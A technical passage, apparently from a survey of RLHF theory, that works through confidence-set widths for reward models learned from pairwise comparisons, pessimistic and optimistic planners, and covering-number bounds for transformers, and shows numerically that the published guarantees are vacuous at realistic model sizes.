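The proofs so far assume that comparisons are independent. An optimistic learner violates this assumption because it chooses what to compare based on earlier answers. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, by Wang, Liu and Jin, analyses such a learner. In each round, it picks the policy and the reward from its confidence set that together give the highest value relative to a fixed reference response. It then runs that policy and asks an annotator to compare the result with the reference, which an arbitrary policy produced at the start.

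The coverage argument barely changes when the choice of each pair depends on earlier observations. Given those observations, the selection rule is the same whether r or r* is true, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio. The next answer still multiplies the ratio by a factor with expected value 1, so the ratio is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to the whole path, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. For a finite class, the width log(|R|/δ) is therefore valid in all rounds simultaneously. With brackets, the expected ratio can grow by a factor of 1 + ε per round, so choosing ε = 1/T adds at most 1 nat to the width over T rounds.

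The accuracy proof also works with adaptive data, but its conclusion is weaker. With independent data, the proof bounds the average error over the distribution of pairs, so the bound applies to new pairs from the same source. The adaptive version bounds the sum of squared errors on pairs that annotators have already compared, and Wang and colleagues state their accuracy lemma in this form. Small errors on old pairs do not guarantee a small error on the next one, which the learner may have chosen because the remaining rewards differ on it.

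A hypothetical class shows how large the gap can be. Suppose there are a million possible responses besides the reference, and the class contains one reward function for each, which gives that response 5 and all others, including the reference, 0. The logarithm of the class size is only about 14 nats. Yet a learner that tries responses one at a time may go through almost all of them before it finds the good one, because a comparison involving one response gives no information about which untried response is best.

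The eluder dimension measures this difficulty. It is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which, at each step, two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier queries but disagree noticeably on the new one. In the example it is close to a million. For linear rewards with d features it is of order d, up to logarithms. Wang and colleagues bound the total loss from choosing imperfect policies. Their bound grows like the square root of the product of the eluder dimension, the number of rounds and ζ, with further factors for the length of an episode and the slope of the link function. Their analysis therefore needs both a small class, to keep ζ small, and a small eluder dimension, so that old answers are informative about new pairs.

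### Published widths

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at c · log(|R|T/δ) for a finite class, with an unspecified constant c. The factor T adds about 14 nats to the logarithm for a million rounds, but the martingale argument gives coverage without it. In a footnote to a related theorem, they note that the bracketing number can replace the number of models when the class is continuous.

Wu and Sun use a different kind of set in their analysis of a randomized learner. At round t, it contains each reward whose predicted win probabilities differ from those of r̂ by at most β in total squared difference over the pairs already compared. They choose β so that the set contains r* with high probability, but don't give its value in the main theorem. Their bound uses the bracketing number of reward differences, at scale 2/T for the logistic link. Since the slope of the logistic function is at most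 1/4, a bracket of that width gives preference brackets of total width at most 1/T, which is the scale Zhan and colleagues use when the number of comparisons is T.

The learner draws a reward from the posterior distribution, which is the distribution over rewards given a prior and the answers so far, and acts as if that reward were correct. It never computes the confidence set. For linear rewards, Wu and Sun also give an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to the maximum-likelihood weights. The variance of that noise plays the role of ζ and is of order (κ + B²)d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights and B bounds the length of the weight vector. The noise the learner needs to explore therefore grows with the number of weights.

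An explicit constant appears in work by Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*. They study a learner that chooses a pair of options in each round and sees a Bradley–Terry preference, where all rewards lie between −S and S. Their threshold at round t is

5/2 + 60(2S + 1) · log(N_T · (e + log(1 + t)) / δ).

Here N_T is a uniform covering number, at scale 1/T, for the excess losses. An excess loss is the difference between the loss under r and the loss under r* on a single comparison. The guarantee holds in all rounds simultaneously, with pairs chosen adaptively. When S = 5, the logarithm is multiplied by 660.

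| Analysis | Condition for a reward to be in the set | Measure of class size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Log-likelihood close to the maximum | L1 brackets of preferences, scale 1/n | c · log(N/δ), c unspecified |
| Wang and colleagues | Log-likelihood close to the maximum | Number of rewards | c · log(\|R\|T/δ), c unspecified |
| Wu and Sun | Win probabilities close to those of r̂ | Uniform brackets of reward differences, scale 2/T | β, value not stated in the theorem |
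| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | Log-likelihood close to the maximum | Uniform cover of excess losses, scale 1/T | 5/2 + 60(2S + 1) · log(…) |

The explicit constant makes a large difference in the running example for the linear head with rewards between −5 and 5 and T = 1 million. Two rewards that differ by at most 1/(2T) on every response have losses within 1/T of each other, so the volume bound again gives a log-covering number of about 69,000 nats. Multiplying by the constant, 660, gives a width of about 45 million nats. But a reward difference is at most 10, so the loss of any reward is at most about 10 nats on a single comparison and about 10 million nats over all million comparisons. The confidence set therefore contains every reward in the class, whatever the annotators answered.

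A reward that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2 nats per comparison, so the threshold can exclude it only once the width falls below n log 2. That takes about 83 million comparisons, or about 85,000 with the width H(1/n) + log(1/δ) + 1 from the bracket proof.

Most of that gap is unnecessary for coverage. The following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose that the excess loss of r is within 1/T of a function in the cover. Lower that function by 1/T and convert it from a loss back into a probability. The result is an upper function for P_r, and its two values add up to at most e^(2/T). The martingale argument then gives coverage through all T rounds with

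ζ = log(N_T/δ) + 2,

which uses the same cover without the factor of 60(2S + 1). Ben Yahmed and colleagues adapt their result from a 2025 paper by Bakhtiari and co-workers that allows for general loss functions. The shorter argument depends on the loss being the negative logarithm of a correctly specified probability. Their main result concerns how the learner's total loss grows with T and κ, up to logarithmic factors, and a constant of 660 does not affect that growth.

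*Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives explicit constants for accuracy, in a theorem about imitating an expert. With one step and two possible actions, its linear case is the Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards. The main term of its bound on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert to the fitted model is then

8d · log(4e³n) · [log(48n²B) + log(1/δ)] / n,

where B bounds the length of the weight vector and the features have length at most 1. For d = 4,096, B = 5, a million comparisons and δ = 0.05, this is about 21.5 nats per comparison. A coin-tossing predictor has a divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the bound is vacuous by that test. It contains two factors that grow with log n, whereas the Hellinger bound contains one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be very large when a fitted probability is close to zero, and controlling it accounts for the extra logarithm.

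## What the width does to a policy guarantee

A confidence set affects a chatbot only through the policy that a planner chooses with it. Zhan and colleagues analyze every step from comparisons to policy in an algorithm called FREEHAND. Their main theorem bounds how much less reward the resulting policy can earn than a competing policy, and the bound grows with the square root of the bracketing entropy.

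### From comparisons to a policy

FREEHAND is the pessimistic planner described earlier, applied to the confidence set C(ζ). Write π_ref for the reference policy, J(π; r) for the average reward of policy π under r, and

V(π, r) = J(π; r) − J(π_ref; r)

for its gain over the reference policy. FREEHAND returns the policy π̂ whose smallest gain over all r in C(ζ) is largest.

Theorem 1 compares π̂ with any fixed target policy π_tar, which may be the best policy of all. Assume the Bradley–Terry model, realizability and rewards between 0 and r_max. If ζ has the value from their coverage proof, then with probability at least 1 − δ

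J(π_tar; r*) − J(π̂; r*) ≤ √( c · C² · κ² · log(N_[](1/n)/δ) / n ).

Here c is an unspecified constant and C, without an argument, is the coverage coefficient defined below.

Since r* lies in the set, the true gain of π̂ is at least its worst-case gain over the set. π̂ is chosen to maximise this worst-case gain, so its worst-case gain is at least the target's. The loss is therefore at most V(π_tar, r*) − V(π_tar, r′), where r′ is the reward in the set that is least favourable to the target. The benefit of pessimism is that this bound doesn't include errors about other policies.

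The remaining steps bound the difference between r* and r′. The accuracy argument and the conversion by κ bound the error in reward differences on the annotated pairs, and C extends that bound to the target policy. Because of the square root, halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons.

### The coverage coefficient

For a reward r, let e(a, b) be the amount by which r* and r disagree about the reward difference between a and b. The coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all r in R, of

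(average of e when a comes from the target and b from the reference) / (root-mean-square of e on the annotated pairs),

or zero if that value is negative.

In the earlier example with responses U, V and W, suppose 80 percent of comparisons pair U with V and 20 percent pair W with U. Suppose also that the reference always answers U and the class allows any rewards. For a target that always answers W, the worst case is a reward that is wrong only about W. If that reward is off by 1 on W, its root-mean-square error on the data is √0.2, so C = 1/√0.2, or about 2.2. If only 1 percent of comparisons involved W, C would be 10, and if none did, C would be infinite.

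Suppose the reference is the policy that wrote the second response in each pair. Then C is at most the square root of the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the policy that wrote the first response. A target that draws 16 responses from the first response's policy and keeps the best one has a ratio of at most 16, so C is at most 4. A target that makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely has a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, so the bound on C is about 10¹⁵. The actual C can be far smaller in a restricted class, such as linear rewards. Enlarging R can therefore weaken the guarantee by increasing both the bracketing number and C.

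Zhan and colleagues also prove that covering each step separately is not enough. In their construction, the annotated responses contain action 1 once and action 2 once in the last two steps, in either order. One candidate reward gives a point for each action 1 in those steps, and the other gives a point for each action 2. Every annotated response scores 1 under both, so no number of comparisons can separate the two rewards. The best policy repeats one action and earns 2, but a policy that repeats the wrong one earns 0. They also prove that a loss of order √((C_tr − 1)/n) is unavoidable for large n, where C_tr is the largest probability ratio over whole responses. Neither result contains the bracketing number, so they justify the coverage factor but not the width.

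When the target is the reference policy, C is zero and the theorem gives J(π̂; r*) ≥ J(π_ref; r*). So if the reference is a policy that generated part of the data, the new policy is at least as good as that policy.

### What the logistic curve costs

For logistic comparisons, the slope is smallest at the largest allowed reward difference, which gives

κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max).

This is about 5.1 at r_max = 1 and about 150 at r_max = 5. The running example's linear head has r_max = 10, which gives the earlier value of about 22,000. At a reward difference of 5, an error of 0.001 in the win probability corresponds to an error of about 0.15 in the reward difference, compared with 0.004 when the two rewards are equal.

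Theorem 1's bound on the loss has a factor of κ, but for the logistic curve a factor of order √κ is enough, as the following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows. The angle arcsin √σ(t) changes with t at the rate ½√σ′(t), and the Hellinger distance h between two predictions is at least 0.9 times the difference between their angles. The squared error in the reward difference is therefore at most 5κh², whereas bounding it through win probabilities gives κ²h². The two bounds are nearly equal at r_max = 1, but at r_max = 10 the first makes the bound on the loss about 66 times smaller.

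Comparing single actions instead of whole responses can also reduce κ. If each of H steps adds to the reward, r_max grows with H and κ grows exponentially. Zhan and colleagues show that with action-level comparisons, κ depends on the largest advantage instead. The advantage measures how an action compares with the optimal policy's average from the same point, and it can be much smaller than the total reward. Their method for this setting picks the action ranked highest by the maximum-likelihood estimate and needs no ζ. Its bound still contains the bracketing number and is proved under the assumption that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare.

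### Three tests of vacuity

The guarantee can become vacuous in three ways, listed here from mildest to most severe. The thresholds are direct calculations, not results from the papers.

**The policy-bound test.** No policy can lose more than r_max, so a bound above r_max is uninformative. The constants from the bracket proof put the average squared Hellinger error at no more than 6ζ/n when ζ has the smallest value that the coverage proof allows. With the conversion above, the loss is at most C√(30κζ/n). The guarantee fails this test once

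ζ ≥ n · r_max² / (30κC²).

The algorithm may still work well in that case, but the theorem no longer shows it.

A constant reward, which gives every response the same score, has a loss of ln 2 nats per comparison. The confidence set therefore contains it once ζ reaches n ln 2, whatever the annotators answered. With real data a smaller width is enough, because the set contains the constant reward once ζ/n reaches ln 2 minus the average training loss of r̂. If that loss is 0.55, the required width is about 0.14n.

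An allowed reward fits a comparison worst when it prefers the losing response by r_max, which gives a loss of ln(1 + e^(r_max)) nats. Once ζ reaches n ln(1 + e^(r_max)), the confidence set contains every reward in R and the comparisons have no influence on the policy. The smaller value ζ = n · r_max is also sufficient, because r̂ is bounded too and cannot fit the comparisons perfectly.

The table gives the three thresholds, in nats, for a million comparisons, with C = 1 in the policy-bound test. C is at most 1 when the target policy wrote the first response in each pair and the reference wrote the second. Most targets of interest would have a larger C and therefore a lower threshold.

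| r_max | κ | Policy-bound test | Constant-reward test | Whole-class test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 6,600 | 693,000 | 1.3 million |
| 5 | 150 | 5,500 | 693,000 | 5.0 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 150 | 693,000 | 10.0 million |

For a linear head with 4,096 weights, the width at the best single scale is about 29,000 nats at r_max = 1, 36,000 at r_max = 5 and 39,000 at r_max = 10. In all three cases it passes the constant-reward and whole-class tests but fails the policy-bound test. Passing that test at C = 1 would take about 5.6 million comparisons at r_max = 1, 8 million at r_max = 5 and 420 million at r_max = 10. With the factor κ² from Theorem 1, the last figure would be about 3 trillion.

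### What a constant reward does to the planner

Failing the constant-reward test can affect which policy FREEHAND returns. Under a constant reward every policy earns the same, so V(π, r) = 0 for all π. If the set contains such a reward, no policy can have a worst-case gain above zero. The reference policy has zero gain under every reward, so it attains the maximum worst-case gain, and FREEHAND may return it.

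Only the theorem's guarantee of doing no worse than the reference is then meaningful, and a developer could meet it without collecting any comparisons. The bound for other targets remains formally true. But even before annotators give any labels, the definition of C, with a constant reward as r, implies that the reference policy loses at most C times the root-mean-square true reward difference on the annotated pairs.

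The planner can do even less if the reward head can shrink its scores and reverse their sign, as a linear head can. Multiplying all true reward differences by a small positive number t, or by −t, gives two rewards that fit almost as well as the constant reward. If ζ is strictly above the level that admits the constant reward, both are in the confidence set for small enough t. A policy that is truly better than the reference has a positive gain under one and a negative gain under the other, so its worst-case gain is negative and the planner rejects it. The planner rejects truly worse policies for the same reason, so FREEHAND returns a policy exactly as good as the reference.

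In the running example, the linear head's confidence set has a width of 39,000 nats. It avoids this outcome by excluding the constant reward only if the average training loss is below about 0.654, compared with 0.693 for coin-tossing. For a full transformer, the outcome depends on how ζ, calculated with the entropy of all the layers, compares with n ln 2.

### Less dependence on κ in online learning

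A learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid most of the harm caused by the flat parts of the logistic curve. Ben Yahmed and colleagues measure regret, the sum over T rounds of the gap between the reward of the best option and the average reward of the two options compared. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks both options at once, choosing the pair that maximises the sum of their estimated rewards plus a bonus. The bonus is the largest disagreement, among rewards in the confidence set, about the difference in reward between the two options.

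As learning proceeds, both options in a pair come close to the best one, and their rewards become nearly equal. The logistic curve is steepest there, with a slope of 1/4, so each answer is informative. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

√(T · D · log N) + κ · D² · log N,

where N is the covering number of the excess losses and D is a version of the eluder dimension. This version weights disagreement about a new pair by the slope of the logistic curve at the true reward difference, which keeps κ out of D for linear rewards. Earlier bounds for linear rewards were of order κd√T, whereas GINOP's is of order d√T + κd³.

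Both terms still contain the covering number and the eluder dimension, and the term that does not grow with √T still contains κ. That term is of lower order only when T is very large. For a linear head with d = 4,096 and κ = 22,000, κd³ is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵. Regret cannot exceed 10 per round, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is no better than the trivial bound of 10T until T reaches about 10¹⁴ comparisons.

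In linear experiments with 10 features, 30 options and 2,000 rounds, Ben Yahmed and colleagues found lower regret for GINOP than for three earlier methods. If κ were 150 here, κd³ would be 150,000, well above the maximum possible regret of 10,000 over 2,000 rounds at r_max = 5, so the theorem would not explain GINOP's lower regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave efficient implementations for general reward classes to future work.

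FREEHAND has no comparable remedy because it cannot choose new pairs. Theorem 1 also uses the smallest slope over all allowed differences, even if most annotated pairs are close in reward.

### What implementations use in place of ζ

Researchers who turn this theory into training methods replace the constraint with a penalty. For each policy, the adversarial reward minimises

V(π, r) − λL(r),

so it lowers the policy's gain but pays λ for every nat of lost fit. A larger λ means less pessimism. Each of the three works below has its own symbol for the coefficient and its own scaling.

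Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, minimise η times the gain plus the average loss per comparison, so λ = 1/(ηn). They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial chatbot. Their theorem sets

η = √(24 log(N/δ)/n) / (1 + e^(r_max))²,

where N is a uniform covering number of the rewards. The training objective that they derive adds an imitation term to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The imitation term raises the probability of the preferred responses. In this practical version η is a hyperparameter, with no calculation of a covering number.

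In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) use a penalty with coefficient α = 1/λ and show that it is equivalent to a likelihood confidence set whose width depends on the policy. For linear rewards and a fixed data set, their theorem takes α = √n. In experiments with three language models on multiple-choice science questions, they tuned the hyperparameters on a validation set. DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training iterations, while their method kept its accuracy. In an online summarisation task, where the sign of the penalty reverses to encourage exploration, they tried α = 0.01 and α = 0.1. They leave rules for choosing α without prior information to future work.

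*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) starts from the constrained problem. For a linear head whose weight vector has length at most B, the width after k comparisons is of order d log(Bk/δ). The practical algorithm replaces that width with a multiplier β, which plays the role of λ. Jia tested β at 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1. The values 0.04 and 0.1 performed about equally well. Setting β = 0 removes the comparisons from the reward model's objective, and the model then failed to learn effectively.

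| Work | Coefficient | Value in the theory | Choice in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | η | Formula with log N and e^(r_max) | Hyperparameter |
| Cen and colleagues | α | √n for a fixed data set | Tuned on a validation set; 0.01 and 0.1 online |
| Jia | β | None; the theory sets ζ instead | Five values tested |

A penalty still implies a width, which is at most 2r_max/λ. The adversarial reward does at least as well as r̂ on the penalised objective, so its log-likelihood falls short of the maximum by at most 1/λ times the difference between their gains. Gains lie between −r_max and r_max, so that difference is at most 2r_max.

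Jia's main experiments ran for 300 episodes with 32 comparisons each, or 9,600 in total, labelled by GPT-4. The reward model was a linear layer on a frozen language model. If that layer had 4,096 weights and r_max were 5, the bracket proof would require a width of about 17,000 nats. A set that wide would fail the constant-reward test, because the constant reward enters at 9,600 · ln 2, or about 6,700 nats. If the code sums the log-likelihood as the published objective does, β = 0.04 keeps the adversarial reward within 250 nats of the best fit, and β = 0.1 keeps it within 100. With a reward for whole responses, the method raised a Llama 2 model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 48.4 to 57.1 percent. That result supports a much milder form of pessimism than the one in the proof.

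The theoretical penalties also imply narrower sets than the bracket proof does. With a million comparisons, a 4,096-weight head and r_max = 5, the formula of Liu and colleagues gives η ≈ 0.00007 and a shortfall of at most about 660 nats. For Cen and colleagues, α = √n gives a shortfall of at most 10,000 nats, compared with the 36,000 needed for the bracket proof.

A penalty can be this small because its proof does not require r* to lie in a set. Instead, the bound on the loss has an extra term, which is 1/η times the amount by which r* can fit worse than the adversarial reward. That amount is of order log N/n, so the extra term is of order log N/(ηn), and the class size appears in the bound instead of the threshold. In the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the main term is proportional to C² + 1, so it does not vanish when the target is the reference policy, and the exact guarantee of doing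 no worse than the reference is lost. For the same linear head with C = 1, the main term is about 8,200 on a reward scale of 5, so this guarantee is also vacuous by the policy-bound test.

To turn the theory into a training objective, Liu and colleagues swap the order of the planner's maximum and the adversary's minimum. They justify the swap by also assuming that the reward class has a convexity property. Linear rewards have this property, but transformers of a fixed size generally do not, because the average of two such networks is usually not another network of the same size.

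## Counting the parameters of a transformer

The proof for a linear head covers the weights, and the same approach works for a full transformer once we bound how much its output can change when its weights change. The resulting entropy is the number of trained weights P times a logarithm. Most of the effort in the published proofs goes into bounding the quantity inside that logarithm, which depends on the network's depth and the size of its weights.

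In this section, T is the number of tokens in the input, D is the width of the hidden states, L (without an argument) is the number of transformer blocks, and M is the largest absolute value a weight may take.

### A grid on the weights

Suppose that changing every weight by at most ρ changes the reward of every response by at most Λρ, so that Λ bounds the network's worst-case sensitivity to changes in its weights. We can then construct a cover in three steps.

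1. Each weight lies between −M and M. A list of ⌈M/ρ⌉ evenly spaced values comes within ρ of every point in that interval, so a grid of ⌈M/ρ⌉ᴾ points comes within ρ of every setting of the P weights.

2. Each grid point is itself a reward function. Any other reward in the class differs from the one at its nearest grid point by at most Λρ on every response.

3. Setting ρ = η/Λ makes the grid an η-cover. Brackets of width ε need η = ε/2, so

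H(ε) ≤ P log⌈2ΛM/ε⌉.

Doubling Λ adds about 0.69 nats per weight. In the running example, the increase totals 5.5 billion nats, far above the whole-class threshold of 10 million nats at r_max = 10.

A toy network shows the effect of depth. Let the reward be the product w_L ⋯ w₂w₁x, where x lies between −1 and 1 and each weight lies between −M and M, with M at least 1. Changing every weight by at most ρ changes the product by at most L·M^(L−1)·ρ, so each weight adds about log(L·Mᴸ/η) nats to the log covering number at resolution η. Depth is an exponent inside the logarithm, so it multiplies log M. With 32 weights and η = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to brackets of width 1/n for a million comparisons, each weight adds about 18 nats at M = 1 and 40 nats at M = 2.

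The grid is also wasteful in this example, because the reward depends only on the product of the weights. Covering this product at M = 2 takes 37 nats, compared with 1,285 for the grid.

### Perturbing one attention head

Attention lets each token collect information from other tokens. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. The score between two tokens is the inner product of one token's query and the other's key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

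Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, work out in full how sensitive a small transformer is to changes in its weights. Suppose every entry of the hidden states has absolute value at most r, queries and keys have two dimensions, and M and r are at least 1. If every weight in the head changes by at most ρ, the change passes through the head as follows.

- Each score changes by at most 4D²r²Mρ.
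- For each token, the attention weights change by at most 8D²r²Mρ in total, because softmax at most doubles the largest change in a score. This bound holds for any number of tokens.
- The values have entries of at most DMr, so the change in the attention weights moves the output by at most 8D³M²r³ρ. The change in the value matrix adds at most Drρ, and the sum is at most 9D³M²r³ρ.

In later layers, the incoming hidden states have also changed. If they differ by at most Δ, the head's output changes by up to a further 9D³M³r²Δ. The factor r² arises because the head multiplies a query, a key and a value, each computed from hidden states, so a change in one is scaled by the sizes of the other two.

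### From one block to many

A transformer block also contains a matrix that combines the heads and a feed-forward network that acts on each token separately. Both multiply the error by further powers of D and M. In the two-block network of Shi and Liao, the error is at most 257·T·D⁸M⁸ρ after the first block and 612,095·T³D²¹M²⁴ρ after the second. The final readout brings the sensitivity to Λ = 612,128·T⁴D²²M²⁵. A grid then gives

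log N(η) ≤ P log(1,224,256 · T⁴D²²M²⁶/η).

The powers of T come from this particular architecture, not from attention itself. The first block has T + 2 heads, and the readout combines all T tokens. A reward model that has a fixed number of heads and computes its score from one token would avoid both dependences on T.

The proof covers a transformer with two blocks and no residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) or layer normalisation (which rescales the hidden states). Its heads have one or two dimensions, and its inputs are points in a cube or on a curved surface inside it, not text. The result therefore illustrates the method but does not bound the entropy of a real reward model.

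The same recursion extends to deeper networks of this kind. Each block increases the bound on the hidden states by a factor of M⁴ and multiplies the error by the square of that bound. After L blocks, the exponent of M is 4L(L + 1) and that of D is (3L + 1)(L + 1), which match the 24 and 21 in the paper for two blocks. For 32 blocks, the exponents are 4,224 and 3,201. Even with M = 1, a width of 4,096 then contributes about 27,000 nats per weight.

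The exponents grow with the square of the depth because the proof allows the hidden states to grow from block to block. Normalisation keeps the input of each layer from growing, so the error grows by a similar factor in every block and log Λ is proportional to L instead of L².

In the running example, if M = 1, the heads have dimension 128, the feed-forward networks have width 16,384 and the normalised hidden states have entries of at most √D, then each block adds about 66 nats to log Λ, and 32 blocks add about 2,100. This rough estimate is not from the paper, and it leaves out the sensitivity of the normalisation itself, which is large when a hidden state is close to zero.

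### A bound for deep transformers on text

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, prove a bound for any number of blocks. Let W be the size of the vocabulary, h the number of heads, F the width of the feed-forward networks and m the number of hidden layers in each of them. If M is at least 1 and F is at least D, then

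log N(η) ≤ (2WD + 4hLD² + 3LmF²) · log(3 + (6h)^(10L²) · (M(F + 1))^(38L²m) · M/η).

The distance is uniform over all sequences of T tokens, so we can substitute the bound directly into H(ε). The original network outputs one number for each word in the vocabulary, and the same cover works if we treat one of those outputs as the reward.

The bound is linear in the vocabulary size because the model stores a vector for each token. It does not depend on the text length T, because attention averages over the tokens, the position signals are fixed and bounded, and the output comes from the last token alone. Kong and colleagues note that an earlier covering bound for softmax transformers has an additional factor of log T.

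Their network has residual connections around attention but no layer normalisation, and the exponents contain L², as in the recursion above. Their main theorem on prediction error adds L²m to the number of weights, but the covering bound supports only a product of the two. The rates in their corollary are unaffected because the depth there grows no faster than a power of a logarithm. The distinction does matter for 32 blocks with one hidden layer in each feed-forward network, where L²m is 1,024.

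The two papers also differ in how large the weights must be. Shi and Liao use softmax to imitate a hard choice of one token, which requires large scores and therefore large weights. For a Lipschitz function of two variables, substituting their weight limit into the covering bound puts a factor that grows like n²⁸ inside the logarithm. With a million data points, this factor alone adds about 390 nats per weight. Kong and colleagues encode positions at several frequencies, which reduces the required weight size from a power of T to a power of log T.

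### Pseudodimension and the problem with softmax

Another way to measure a class is to count the patterns it can produce on a sample. The pseudodimension is the largest m for which there are m inputs, each with a threshold, on which functions in the class can produce all 2ᵐ patterns of values above and below the thresholds. A bound on the pseudodimension gives a sample-based cover without limiting the size of the weights.

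*On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (Gurevych, Kohler and Şahin, 2021) follows this route for a transformer that classifies sequences. It replaces softmax with a hard maximum, so each token attends only to the token with the highest score. For a fixed input, the space of weights then splits into regions where the output after L blocks is a polynomial in the weights of degree at most 8ᴸ.

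A standard result limits the number of sign patterns that such polynomials can produce, and the limit depends on the degree only through its logarithm. For 32 blocks the degree may be as high as 8 × 10²⁸, but its logarithm is only 67. Since the regions must be divided again in every block, depth enters the final bound as L²:

log N(η) ≤ c · P₀ · L² · log(max{L, h, F, d_k, T}) · log(β/η).

Here P₀ is the number of nonzero weights, d_k is the dimension of the queries, and c is an unspecified constant. The bound applies to outputs truncated to [−β, β], which is similar to assuming bounded rewards.

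This cover measures the average difference between functions on the observed inputs. Because it is sample-based, it does not give a value for H(ε).

The polynomial argument also fails for real attention, because softmax contains exponentials and the output of one softmax layer enters the exponentials of the next. Kong and colleagues write that the corresponding dimension of softmax attention is hard to control and leads to suboptimal rates in regression problems, so they limit the size of the weights.

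Finite precision gives a simple bound that avoids this difficulty. If a computer stores each of the P weights in b bits, the class has at most 2^(bP) functions. Producing 2ᵐ different patterns takes at least 2ᵐ functions, so the pseudodimension is at most bP. For the running example, with 16 bits per weight, this bound is 128 billion, whatever form of attention the model uses.

### Counting stored models

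The same count gives a width for the confidence set directly. A class with at most 2^(bP) functions is finite, so the coverage proof for finite classes applies and gives

ζ = P · b · ln 2 + log(1/δ).

This width does not require a grid, a bound on the weights or a calculation of sensitivity. It holds for any architecture, including one with residual connections and layer normalisation. However, it requires a slightly stronger form of realizability, since one of the stored models must reproduce the true preferences exactly.

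In the running example, each weight contributes 16 ln 2, or about 11.1 nats, and the total is 89 billion nats. The table compares this contribution per weight with the values from the other bounds at η = 5 × 10⁻⁷. We calculated all rows except the one for storage, using M = 1, D = 4,096 and F = 16,384. For the rows with 32 blocks, we also assumed 32 heads and one hidden layer in each feed-forward network. The formulas from the papers give only orders of magnitude, because the papers' architectures differ from that of the running example.

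| Method | Setting | Nats per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit storage | Any architecture | 11.1 |
| Formula of Shi and Liao | 2 blocks, T = 1,000 | 240 |
| Grid with normalised hidden states | 32 blocks, rough calculation | 2,100 |
| Formula of Gurevych and colleagues | 32 blocks, β = 5, hard maximum | 160,000 times an unspecified constant |
| Formula of Kong and colleagues | 32 blocks | 430,000 |

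The count that multiplies the logarithm can also be larger. In Kong and colleagues' formula, it is about 95 billion for these dimensions, mainly because each head in their model has two full 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The entropy bound is then about 4 × 10¹⁶ nats, more than 400,000 times the figure for 16-bit storage.

The three papers that prove these bounds use them for a different purpose, to study how fast the error falls as the sample grows, with networks whose size grows more slowly than n. In Shi and Liao's theorem, for example, the number of weights grows like √n for a Lipschitz function of two variables. Large factors inside the logarithm then have little effect on the rate. A reward model with 8,000 weights per comparison is far outside that regime.

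A finer analysis of sensitivity would not make the grid small enough. A grid that allows at least two values for every weight has at least 2ᴾ points, so the logarithm of its size is at least P ln 2. The constant reward enters the confidence set at n ln 2, so a full grid fails the constant-reward test whenever the model has at least as many weights as there are comparisons, however small Λ is. To pass the test, a cover would have to keep most weights, or most directions in weight space, at a single value.

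### Bits in the model and bits in the data

For a stored model, the constant-reward test reduces to a simple comparison. Dividing both sides of the condition ζ < n ln 2 by ln 2 gives

n > P · b + log₂(1/δ).

The number of comparisons must exceed the number of bits in the model. The last term is only about 4 bits at δ = 0.05.

The intuition for this condition is that n comparisons, each with two possible outcomes, have 2ⁿ possible sequences of outcomes. A class of 2ⁿ or more functions is large enough that it could contain an almost perfect fit for every sequence, so a good fit need not be evidence that the reward is right.

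The running example has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits and 10⁶ comparisons, so the model has 128,000 times too many bits. The calculated width is about 89,000 nats per comparison, so the model also fails the whole-class test. Even at r_max = 10, passing that test would require nearly 9 billion comparisons.

The condition n > Pb also understates the number of comparisons needed, because it leaves out the training loss of the best fit. With the average loss of 0.55 nats used earlier, excluding the constant reward takes about 620 billion comparisons instead of 128 billion.

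The policy-bound test is even harder. With the smaller constants for a finite class and a coverage coefficient of C = 1, it requires about 7 trillion comparisons at r_max = 1, 8 trillion at r_max = 5 and 290 trillion at r_max = 10.

A width of 89 billion nats is never actually necessary for coverage. The coarsest possible bracket has l = 0 and u = 1 for both outcomes, and it contains every preference model. Its upper values add up to 2, so the expected likelihood ratio over n comparisons is at most 2ⁿ. The coverage argument then gives

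ζ = n ln 2 + log(1/δ)

for any class, however large. For a million comparisons, this is about 693,000 nats. But a set this wide always contains the constant reward. Counting bits improves on this trivial width only when the model has fewer bits than there are comparisons.

### Can the count be reduced?

Many weight settings give the same function, so 2^(bP) overstates the size of the class. For example, reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward network leaves its output unchanged. With 16,384 hidden units in each of 32 blocks, these reorderings reduce the logarithm of the count by about 4.6 million nats. This reduction is more than the constant-reward test allows for a million comparisons, but only 0.005 percent of the total of 89 billion nats.

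Lower precision helps more. Storing the weights in 4 bits reduces the requirement from 128 billion comparisons to 32 billion, though even a single bit per weight would require 8 billion. But lower precision also shrinks the class, which makes it less plausible that the class contains the true reward.

Training only some of the weights reduces P itself, but the reduction has to be large. Kong and colleagues give a typical vocabulary size of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. For 100,000 tokens, a table of token vectors with 4,096 numbers each has about 410 million weights, which take up 6.6 billion bits. A developer who trained only that table would still need more than 6 billion comparisons to pass the constant-reward test.

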